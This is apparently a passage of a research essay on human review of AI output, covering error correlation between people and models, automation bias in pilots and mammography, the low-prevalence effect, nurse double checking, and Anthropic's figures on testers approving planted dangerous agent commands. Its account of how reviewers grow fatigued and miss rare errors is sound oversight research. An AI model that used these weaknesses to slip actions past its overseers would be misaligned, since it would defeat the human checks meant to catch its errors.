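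For language models, the best medical evidence comes from written cases. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), Zöller and colleagues compared doctors and language models on 2,133 such cases in 2025. The doctors' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with paid raters.

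Amoei and colleagues warn that doctors and models can err on the same cases even when their errors have different causes. For example, a tired doctor may make a mistake on the same confusing case for which a model invents a reference. Doctors and models can also share a cause of error, such as fixating on a first impression, but make the error on different patients. A doctor's answer can also influence the model's. In a sample of 58 cases from one trial, a model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published how often its own unaided doctors and a language model are each right or wrong on the same cases, and they propose an audit to measure this.

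### Image recognition since 2020

Researchers have compared human and machine errors for longer in image recognition than in any other field. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, written κ (kappa). Its formula has the same form as CAPA's, but here two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If the observers are equally accurate, κ equals φ. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ in terms of copying. For two equally accurate observers, κ would be 0.33 if the second copied the first on a third of the images and answered independently on the rest.

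Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard neural networks and one inspired by the brain. One test used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, 0.07 between people and the widely used network ResNet-50, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and the brain-inspired network. A person's errors were thus almost independent of ResNet-50's, while the brain-inspired network made mostly the same errors as ResNet-50.

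These images were likely to bring out differences, because networks of that kind relied heavily on texture. As with φ, unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can go. In another test, which used black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%, so κ could not have exceeded 0.56 even if people had been wrong only on images that the networks also got wrong. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later, larger study that compared people with 52 networks. They found that the gap between people and machines was real, but that many of the differences between individual networks could be due to chance. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, since even with 400 the margin of uncertainty on κ is about as wide as the gap between people and machines.

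People's errors resemble each other from an early age. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared age groups on distorted images and found an average κ of 0.36 between people of different ages but only 0.13 between people and models.

Newer models make errors more like people's. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distorted images by how hard people found them, to compare errors at similar levels of difficulty. People still generally agreed with each other more than models agreed with them, but models trained on both images and text came closest. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than people. Four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched people's errors as closely as people matched each other's. The median for the other 30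 was 78% of that level.

The test had only 80 images, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend. It also used silhouettes, the images on which better networks already made more human-like errors in 2020. The gap remains on other images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 models built to resist misleading changes to an image, and the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

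The trend toward more human-like errors in AI models is a drawback for anyone who relies on a person to check their output, though vision scientists who want to model human sight welcome it.

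## What changes when the person sees the AI's answer first

The raters in Shi and colleagues' study caught 36.7% of Sonnet's errors when they worked alone, but only 20.6% when they saw its suggestions. Most reviewers also see the AI's answer first. A radiologist reads a scan with the software's marks already on it, and a programmer reads code that a model has written.

Seeing the AI's output can change a reviewer's judgement in several ways. People look at whatever the AI has marked and may search the rest less carefully. They may want stronger evidence before they report a problem, because they assume the AI would have flagged anything serious. If they are unsure, its answer gives them a reason to stop hesitating. If they already lean towards the same answer, they may count the agreement as independent confirmation, even though they and the AI relied on the same evidence.

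A simple formula gives an idea of the damage. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss a share m of the AI's errors. Suppose also that seeing the AI's answer has the same effect as copying it on a share c of those cases and judging the rest alone. Then:

conditional miss rate = c + (1 − c)m

If c is 30%, a reviewer who would have missed 10% of the errors now misses 37%, while one who would have missed 60% now misses 72%. The increase is larger for the better reviewer because they would have caught more of the errors on their own.

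### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights. They used "automation bias" to mean relying on automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. The pilots made both kinds of error that this bias leads to. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not announce it. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong.

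*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured how many of these errors come from the automation itself. Eighty students flew a simplified simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

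| | Events | Right responses with the aid | Right responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All** | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

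The students with the aid still did better overall, gaining 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and losing six on the other 12. But an organisation that has a person check an AI's work wants that person mainly for the cases the AI gets wrong. If mistakes on those 12 events had mattered twice as much as other mistakes, the students would have done better without the aid.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. However, students who felt the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

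### Computer prompts in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer. A human reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The designers meant the marks only to draw attention to things the reader might overlook, so in principle the marks could help the reader find a cancer but never make them miss one.

A British trial of one such tool, R2 ImageChecker, found no significant average effect on 50 readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues at City University in London wanted to know what readers did when the tool failed, but it had missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, too few to study. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), they therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, either by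 leaving the mammogram unmarked or by marking only the wrong places.

Twenty readers from the trial read these cases with the tool's output and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The rate may have been low because the cases were hard, so the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the output.

| | Cancers | Missed with the tool's output | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
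| Marked correctly | 10 | 19% | 10% |
| Marked only in the wrong places | 11 | 47% | 34% |
| Not marked | 9 | 79% | 54% |

Some cancers were missed by both the tool and the readers, partly because they were hard to detect and partly because the tool's output influenced the readers who saw it. Readers who didn't see the output still missed 43% of the 20 cancers the tool had missed, but only 10% of those it had marked correctly. That gap comes from cancers that were hard for both the readers and the tool. Readers who saw the output missed 61% of the cancers the tool had missed.

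Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those, readers who saw the tool's output missed 67% of the cancers it hadn't marked, while readers who didn't see it missed 46%, so invisible cancers don't explain the difference. None of the 20 readers with the output recalled two of the women, but six of the 19 readers without it recalled one of them and four recalled the other, so some cases that everyone with the output missed were detectable.

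The comparison was not randomized, because Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the output also missed more of the correctly marked cancers and recalled fewer healthy women (10% against 14%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both would fit a group that was generally more reluctant to recall. Such reluctance could explain part of the 25-percentage-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it.

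The test was also unusual because half of the women had cancer, far more than in real screening, and the tool did much worse than it had in the trial. The researchers hid this drop in performance from the readers, and some didn't notice it. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer seemed distracting. People who review an AI's work may be just as slow to notice that the AI has become worse.

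The City University group later reanalyzed the original trial, in which every reader had judged all 180 cases both with and without the tool. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) sorted cancers by how many readers had missed them unaided, and readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases unaided. This revealed two effects that the trial's average had hidden. With the tool, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest.

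The tool correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 hard ones, so it helped readers least where they most needed help. It may have hurt the best readers most because they caught more of the hard cancers without it (40%, compared with 29% for the other readers).

This second analysis is weaker evidence than the first. Povyakalo and colleagues call it exploratory, and they set the group boundaries after looking at the data. They also chose the six best readers by their unaided results, and people chosen for a good result tend to do less well the next time, with or without a tool. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to how many cancers they caught. But if the six readers' 11-point lead on hard cancers was due to luck, so was most of their later fall.

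### Whether complacency is the cause

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, argue that it is too simple to blame such errors on complacency, as people often do. A complacent user trusts the machine too much and stops making an effort, but some of the mammogram readers had said they mistrusted the tool, and its output still seems to have affected their decisions.

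An alternative explanation is that the readers were reasoning sensibly. The tool placed about two marks on an average case, and most were false alarms, so readers learned that a mark was weak evidence of cancer. The absence of marks was more informative. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial contained six to 11 unmarked healthy cases but only one or two unmarked cancers. A reader who learned from this to treat an unmarked mammogram as probably healthy was right, but badly prepared for a set with nine unmarked cancers.

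Readers may also have raised their threshold for recalling anyone. A screening clinic can't recall too many healthy women, so a reader who recalls more women because of the marks may compensate by requiring stronger signs in unmarked areas. Reading with the marks may catch more cancers overall, but it misses some that the same reader would have caught alone.

Some readers probably used the marks as a diagnosis, which the designers had not intended, and decided that something suspicious was harmless if the tool had not marked it. In the original trial, readers who were unsure about a healthy woman tended to move towards the correct decision not to recall her when they saw the tool's output. The same reassurance can lead readers not to recall a woman who has cancer.

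False alarms from the tool can do harm even when readers don't rely on it. Readers feel obliged to work out why each mark is there, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. They may also dismiss a correct mark, and so miss a cancer, if it sits among several obviously false ones.

Eye-tracking supports the idea that people search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in *Radiology* in which readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. They also looked at fewer points and for less time. Readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. The shorter look could reflect complacency or a sensible decision to spend the time elsewhere.

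Complacency probably plays some part, since Skitka's students made more errors if they felt the aid had taken over responsibility. But if the other mechanisms matter too, telling reviewers to be more careful will solve only part of the problem.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure an AI's influence more directly by planting errors in its advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

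The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81% and 25%. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap may be the benefit of right advice. The researchers also chose the error rate of 12 in 40. But wrong advice can be worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below its unaided level.

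Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group gave only 30 ratings, so chance could partly explain why this result differs from the one for Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. It may also be easier to dismiss a false finding that the AI reports than to notice a real one that it misses.

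The copying formula puts these results on one scale. The last column shows how often people would have had to copy the AI's errors to produce the change.

| | Wrong without the AI | Wrong after seeing its error | Equivalent share copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's students, events the aid did not announce | 3% | 41% | 39% |
| City University readers, cancers the tool missed | 43% | 61% | 32% |
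| Inexperienced aneurysm readers, false findings | 37% | 77% | 63% |
| Moderately experienced aneurysm readers, false findings | 40% | 53% | 22% |
| Very experienced aneurysm readers, false findings | 37% | 37% | 0% |

The share is 44% for Shi and colleagues' raters, who saw Sonnet's suggestions. It measures the size of the effect but not its cause, because a reader who only searches less carefully produces the same numbers as one who copies the automated answer. It does separate the automation's influence from the difficulty of the task. Without automated help, the City University readers were wrong far more often than Skitka's students (43% against 3%), but the automation influenced them slightly less (32% against 39%).

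Doctors who take advice from language models are also vulnerable. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with doctors who received only correct ones. All of them had trained in the use of AI, and they could choose whether to consult it. According to Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx*, doctors in the comparison group scored 84.9%, and those who received wrong advice scored 14 percentage points lower. They were 18 points less accurate on their top-choice diagnosis. (Patel presents this as the effect of using AI at all, but both groups had AI advice.)

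It is less certain how far this applies to programmers who review a model's code, since they can run the code as well as read it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI's advice can make a person less accurate even if the person trusts it exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

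In the model, a person estimating an unknown quantity, such as the size of a risk, starts with a prior belief and some evidence, then receives the AI's estimate. The person's evidence and the AI's both consist of equally reliable pieces from a common pool. The more pieces an estimate rests on, the higher its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The precisions of the prior belief, the person's evidence and the AI's estimate are τ₀, τH and τA. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has.

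The person knows all three precisions and weights the sources accordingly, but ignores the overlap. The average squared error is then:

person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τH)

person with the AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The 1/T is what the error would be with no overlap, and the rest is the penalty for overlap. The advice makes the person worse off if more than half of the AI's evidence is already familiar (λ > ½) and the AI is too weak to make up for it:

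τA < (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1)

Suppose the person has ten pieces of evidence, the prior belief is worth another ten, and the AI has five. If ten pieces count as a precision of 1, the person's error without the AI's advice is 0.50. If the person already has one of the AI's five pieces, the advice reduces the error to 0.43. If the person already has four of them, the advice increases the error to 0.53, because the person counts those four pieces twice. Allowing for the overlap would have reduced the error to 0.49.

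The person in this example also becomes more confident while becoming less accurate. They treat the AI as an independent source, so they believe their error is only 0.40. A reviewer may be making this mistake if they read a document, then a model's assessment of it, and feel doubly sure.

A stronger AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the overlap stayed at 80%, the AI's advice would help this person only if the AI had more than 12 pieces of evidence, and an AI with that much evidence would be more accurate alone than the person would be with or without its advice. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it keeps drawing on the same pool of information. In this example, the person and the AI together can be more accurate than either alone only if the overlap is below 75%.

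This is theory, and nobody has yet measured λ for a real reviewer. The model also assumes that people ignore overlap completely, while many probably allow for some of it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* hints at the same problem in trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The study suggests that the AI's output may have passively reassured them, rather than prompting them to look at the image afresh.

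### Training, explanations and showing less

Skitka tested training and reminders in a second experiment with 144 students. Those with ordinary instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong directives on average. Telling students that they must check every directive made no significant difference (3.31), and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, which is a third fewer but still 43% of the wrong directives. The training had no effect on errors of omission, perhaps because people have nothing to check when the system gives no directive.

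The trial with AI-trained doctors also suggests that training isn't enough. But it had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented some errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that showing reviewers the AI's explanations doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. Amin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others with similar findings. Explanations could help a reviewer check the AI's reasons as well as its answer, but a plausible explanation may also give the reviewer a better reason to accept a wrong answer.

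Showing less of the AI's output also has limits. The mammography tool gave only marks, not a diagnosis, and readers drew conclusions when there were no marks. Amin and colleagues suggest designing systems that separate what is new to the person from what the person already knows. In their model, this would remove the double counting, but the system would have to identify what the reviewer has already taken into account.

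### Judging first

The most direct remedy is for reviewers to judge each case before they see the AI's answer. If they record that judgement, and any objection leads to a further check even if they later change their minds, the organisation keeps the protection of an unaided reviewer. In the City University study, readers who did not see the tool's output caught 57% of the cancers the tool had missed, while readers who saw it caught 39%. Judging first could have recovered at most those 18 percentage points.

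Asking people to judge first is not enough. The City University readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's output, and not to drop a decision to recall because the tool had left an area unmarked. But they did not have to record a decision first, so they could wait to see the tool's marks before deciding.

Even a recorded judgement may not be fully independent. Alberdi and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that a reader who knows the marks are coming may put off a doubtful recall until they appear. The extra step could also add to time pressure and make the search less thorough. They tested neither possibility. Amin and colleagues do cite some evidence for measures of this kind. Zana Buçinca and others reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance.

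Judging before seeing the AI's answer has three drawbacks. It takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task on every case, including the many that the AI gets right. None of these studies measured how much time. It can also produce more false alarms. The City University readers who didn't see the tool's output recalled 14 of every 100 healthy women, while those who did recalled 10, although that difference could be chance. And if the first judgement is also the final one, the reviewer loses the AI's help. Skitka's students got 72 of the 88 ordinary events right without the aid and 83 with it. Showing the AI's answer afterwards can restore much of that help, as long as the reviewer can't erase the first judgement.

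How long it takes to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer depends on the task. A radiologist can read a mammogram unaided in under a minute. A programmer reviewing a thousand lines of generated code can't write an independent version first without losing most of the benefit of using the model. The programmer could still write down beforehand what the code should do and which cases are likely to break it, which takes much less time and preserves some independent judgement.

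## Rare errors, heavy workloads and several reviewers

Even a reviewer who judges every case before seeing the AI's answer tends to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, when there are many cases to get through, and when they no longer do the work themselves. All three conditions tend to come with a better AI, so improving the AI can weaken the check on it.

### Why people miss rare errors

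In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, meaning they wanted more evidence first, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. One leading theory adds that they also give up searching sooner.

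An example shows how much a higher threshold can matter. Suppose a reviewer gives each item a suspicion score and objects if it is above a threshold. The scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for correct items and 3 for items with errors. Of 1,000 items, 10 contain errors.

| Threshold | Errors missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 (7%) | 66 | 67 |
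| 2.5 | 3.1 (31%) | 6 | 9 |

The higher threshold is sensible if all mistakes matter equally, because it cuts the total from 67 to 9. (A threshold of about 3 gives the fewest total mistakes and misses half of the errors.) But an organisation that employs the reviewer to catch errors misses more than four times as many at the higher threshold.

A better AI is still safer overall. If Wolfe's figures applied to its reviewer, cutting the AI's error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce uncaught errors about 12-fold, from 3.5% of cases to 0.3%. But anyone who assumed that the reviewer would still miss only 7% of the AI's errors would expect 0.07%, less than a quarter of that 0.3%.

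The effect may be smaller for people who review AI output than in Wolfe's experiment. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because being told repeatedly that nothing was there made them expect nothing even more. In some tests of spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, rarity had no reliable effect without such feedback, and many reviewers of AI output don't get it. Smaller studies also tended to report the largest effects, which suggests publication bias. But the effect was no weaker in professionals than in novices. Also, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images in most of the experiments, and a good AI may make errors much less often than that.

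Organisations can plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed in test images with known targets and told people afterwards how they had done. People then missed fewer real targets, but the benefit depended on how often the test images contained the same kind of target. A company that plants only one kind of mistake may therefore teach its reviewers to look for that kind.

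Other remedies have done less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also increased false alarms.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But people can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. Their skills also fade without practice, so even an experienced operator may be unprepared for an emergency after years of monitoring. And if a computer has the job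 because it decides faster or weighs more information than a person can, nobody can check each decision as the computer makes it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's essay made an argument but reported no experiment. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that poor monitoring of automation occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. A person whose only job is to review an AI may therefore do better than one who reviews it between other tasks, as most programmers do.

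### Approving an AI agent's commands

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

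A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its classifier, an automated check that blocks risky actions. The published counts give this table:

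| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers caught six, so putting one of these testers behind the classifier would have reduced uncaught commands by only 5%. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their failures had been independent, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of 1.1. This low ratio offers little reassurance, because a checker who misses 86% of the dangerous commands can't have a ratio above 1.16.

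The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the study chose when to show the dangerous command, and people who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and affect more of the work. They may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

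Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either turned them off at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. A programmer guarding a company's database might catch far more than 13.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

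### How much a second person adds

If one reviewer is weak, an organisation can add another. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have had to estimate how much this helps, because a plant's safety may depend on one technician noticing another's mistake. Their standard method comes from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

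Swain and Guttmann start with a person's basic error rate, k, which is the chance of failing at a task considered in isolation. If someone has already failed at a related task, the chance of a second failure rises part of the way from k towards 1. The size of that step, d, depends on how closely the tasks or people are connected:

chance of second failure = d + (1 − d)k

This has the same form as the earlier formula for a reviewer who copies some of the AI's answers. Swain and Guttmann use five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the equation for each. (THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the name of the handbook's method.) If both people have a basic error rate of 0.01, the results are:

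| Dependence | d | Chance of second failure | At k = 0.01 | Both fail, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Even low dependence makes joint failures six times as common as under independence. It also limits the benefit of a better checker. If the second person's basic error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, their chance of missing the first person's error falls only from 0.06 to 0.051.

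Swain and Guttmann considered full independence between two people very unusual. They advise assuming more dependence if the tasks are close together in time or space, or if the people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Dependence also varies with the kind of error. In their example of someone checking their own tax return, adding up a column of figures again in the same order gives high dependence, and adding it in the opposite direction gives low dependence. Waiting a day may make the second addition practically independent of the first. But a person who has misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it the same way the next day.

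These levels are based on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann chose values that gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and they called these values interim. They had rejected an earlier version, with steps of roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, because it left too large a gap between zero and low dependence. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the values have no documented technical basis.

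Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate d from data, using records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, but each is based on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 trials. They also assumed a basic error rate of 0.001 for every action, although students failed at one of them in a third of trials. Using the observed rate for that action would lower one estimate from 53% to about 30%. Since each student performed both actions in a pair, the results can't be used to judge how well one person checks another.

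### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals offer better evidence on whether adding a second reviewer helps, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent double check, each nurse separately confirms details such as the drug, the dose and the patient. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something that may influence the answer, such as the dose they just calculated.

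*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses gave medicines that sometimes contained planted errors, using both single and independent double checking. Single checking caught 66.3% of the errors and double checking caught 77.7%. If each nurse caught 66.3% and their misses were independent, a pair would catch 88.6%, so the second check added about half the protection that independence would have given.

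The handbook's formula gives a similar result. A single nurse missed 33.7% of errors and a pair missed 22.3%, so the second nurse missed about 66% of the errors that one nurse would have missed. That gives a d of 0.49, almost exactly the handbook's value for high dependence, though the trial's margins of error allow for much higher or lower values. This d reflects every reason both nurses missed the same errors, including that some errors are hard for any nurse to notice.

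One of those reasons is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the task. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Overall, double checking did not significantly help these nurses (73% of errors caught with a single check, 67% with a double check), but for experienced nurses it raised the share caught from 63% to 83%. Adding a second checker can therefore make the first less effective, even if the two never discuss the case. Double checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

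Real wards rarely achieve this much independence. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, but nurses did one independently for only 36, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases the check was primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. Compulsory double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29% lower odds of an error, but nurses who choose to do an extra check may also be more careful in other ways.

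*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of double-checking, ten of which looked at why nurses skip or shorten the checks. Common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, having no colleague free to help and a belief that the risk was low. Each nurse may also leave responsibility to the other, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior one. The rarity of errors also contributes. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse said a familiar dose needed no full check because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

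Older evidence is mixed. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checking and 2.98 with single checking, though its researchers questioned whether the difference was clinically relevant. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found too little evidence to say that double checking reduces errors or harm. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation of ending compulsory double checks for high-risk medicines that found no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 children. If most of the checks had been primed, as in the observed hospital, ending them would have removed little protection.

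An organisation that requires two people to approve an AI's output could have the same problem. Two signatures don't show that either person examined the output as carefully as someone working alone would have.

### An AI that checks a person

The AI can instead be the second checker. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even a mediocre AI could make a laboratory much safer this way. People overlook hazards because they are tired, absorbed in something else or used to cutting corners, while an AI doesn't get tired or bored. Radpour concludes that an AI's errors are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, as long as people don't simply defer to it.

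Radpour does not measure how often people and AI miss the same hazard. The paper's main figures come from multiplying assumed error rates, which treats the errors as independent. For example, if a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, they would both miss the same 6% of hazards. But if their errors had a φ of 0.41, the correlation that Shi and colleagues measured between people and models, that share would be 13.5%, and the AI would lower the person's miss rate by 6.5 percentage points instead of 14. Radpour also cites a study in which AI support cut doctors' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The drop is evidence that the support helped, but it doesn't show that the doctors' and the AI's errors were independent.

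Anthropic's experiment provides some of the missing evidence. Its classifier blocked 800 (88%) of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved and 96% of the 143 they rejected. The commands that testers missed were slightly harder for the classifier too, but it still caught most of them. This supports Radpour's argument for one kind of lapse, approving an obviously dangerous command out of habit. The classifier and human reviewers could have many more misses in common when people lack knowledge or the evidence is unclear.

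Radpour treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with a missed hazard. Too many false alarms can still lead people to ignore warnings, but a reasonably accurate AI can also make a person's job easier by raising the share of real problems among the cases they see. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of dangerous actions and 1% of safe ones. A person who reviews only the flagged actions sees about 11 in every 1,000, and about 8% of those are dangerous instead of 0.1%. They have more time for each case and more reason to expect a problem, but nobody reviews the 11% of dangerous actions that the classifier doesn't flag.

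## How separate judgements are combined into one decision

When a person reviews only the actions that a classifier flags, the system stops a dangerous action only if both of them object to it. An organisation could instead stop the action if either objects, which would change the level of protection even if each checker made the same mistakes as before. Differences between the errors of a person and an AI help only if the rule for combining their judgements makes use of them.

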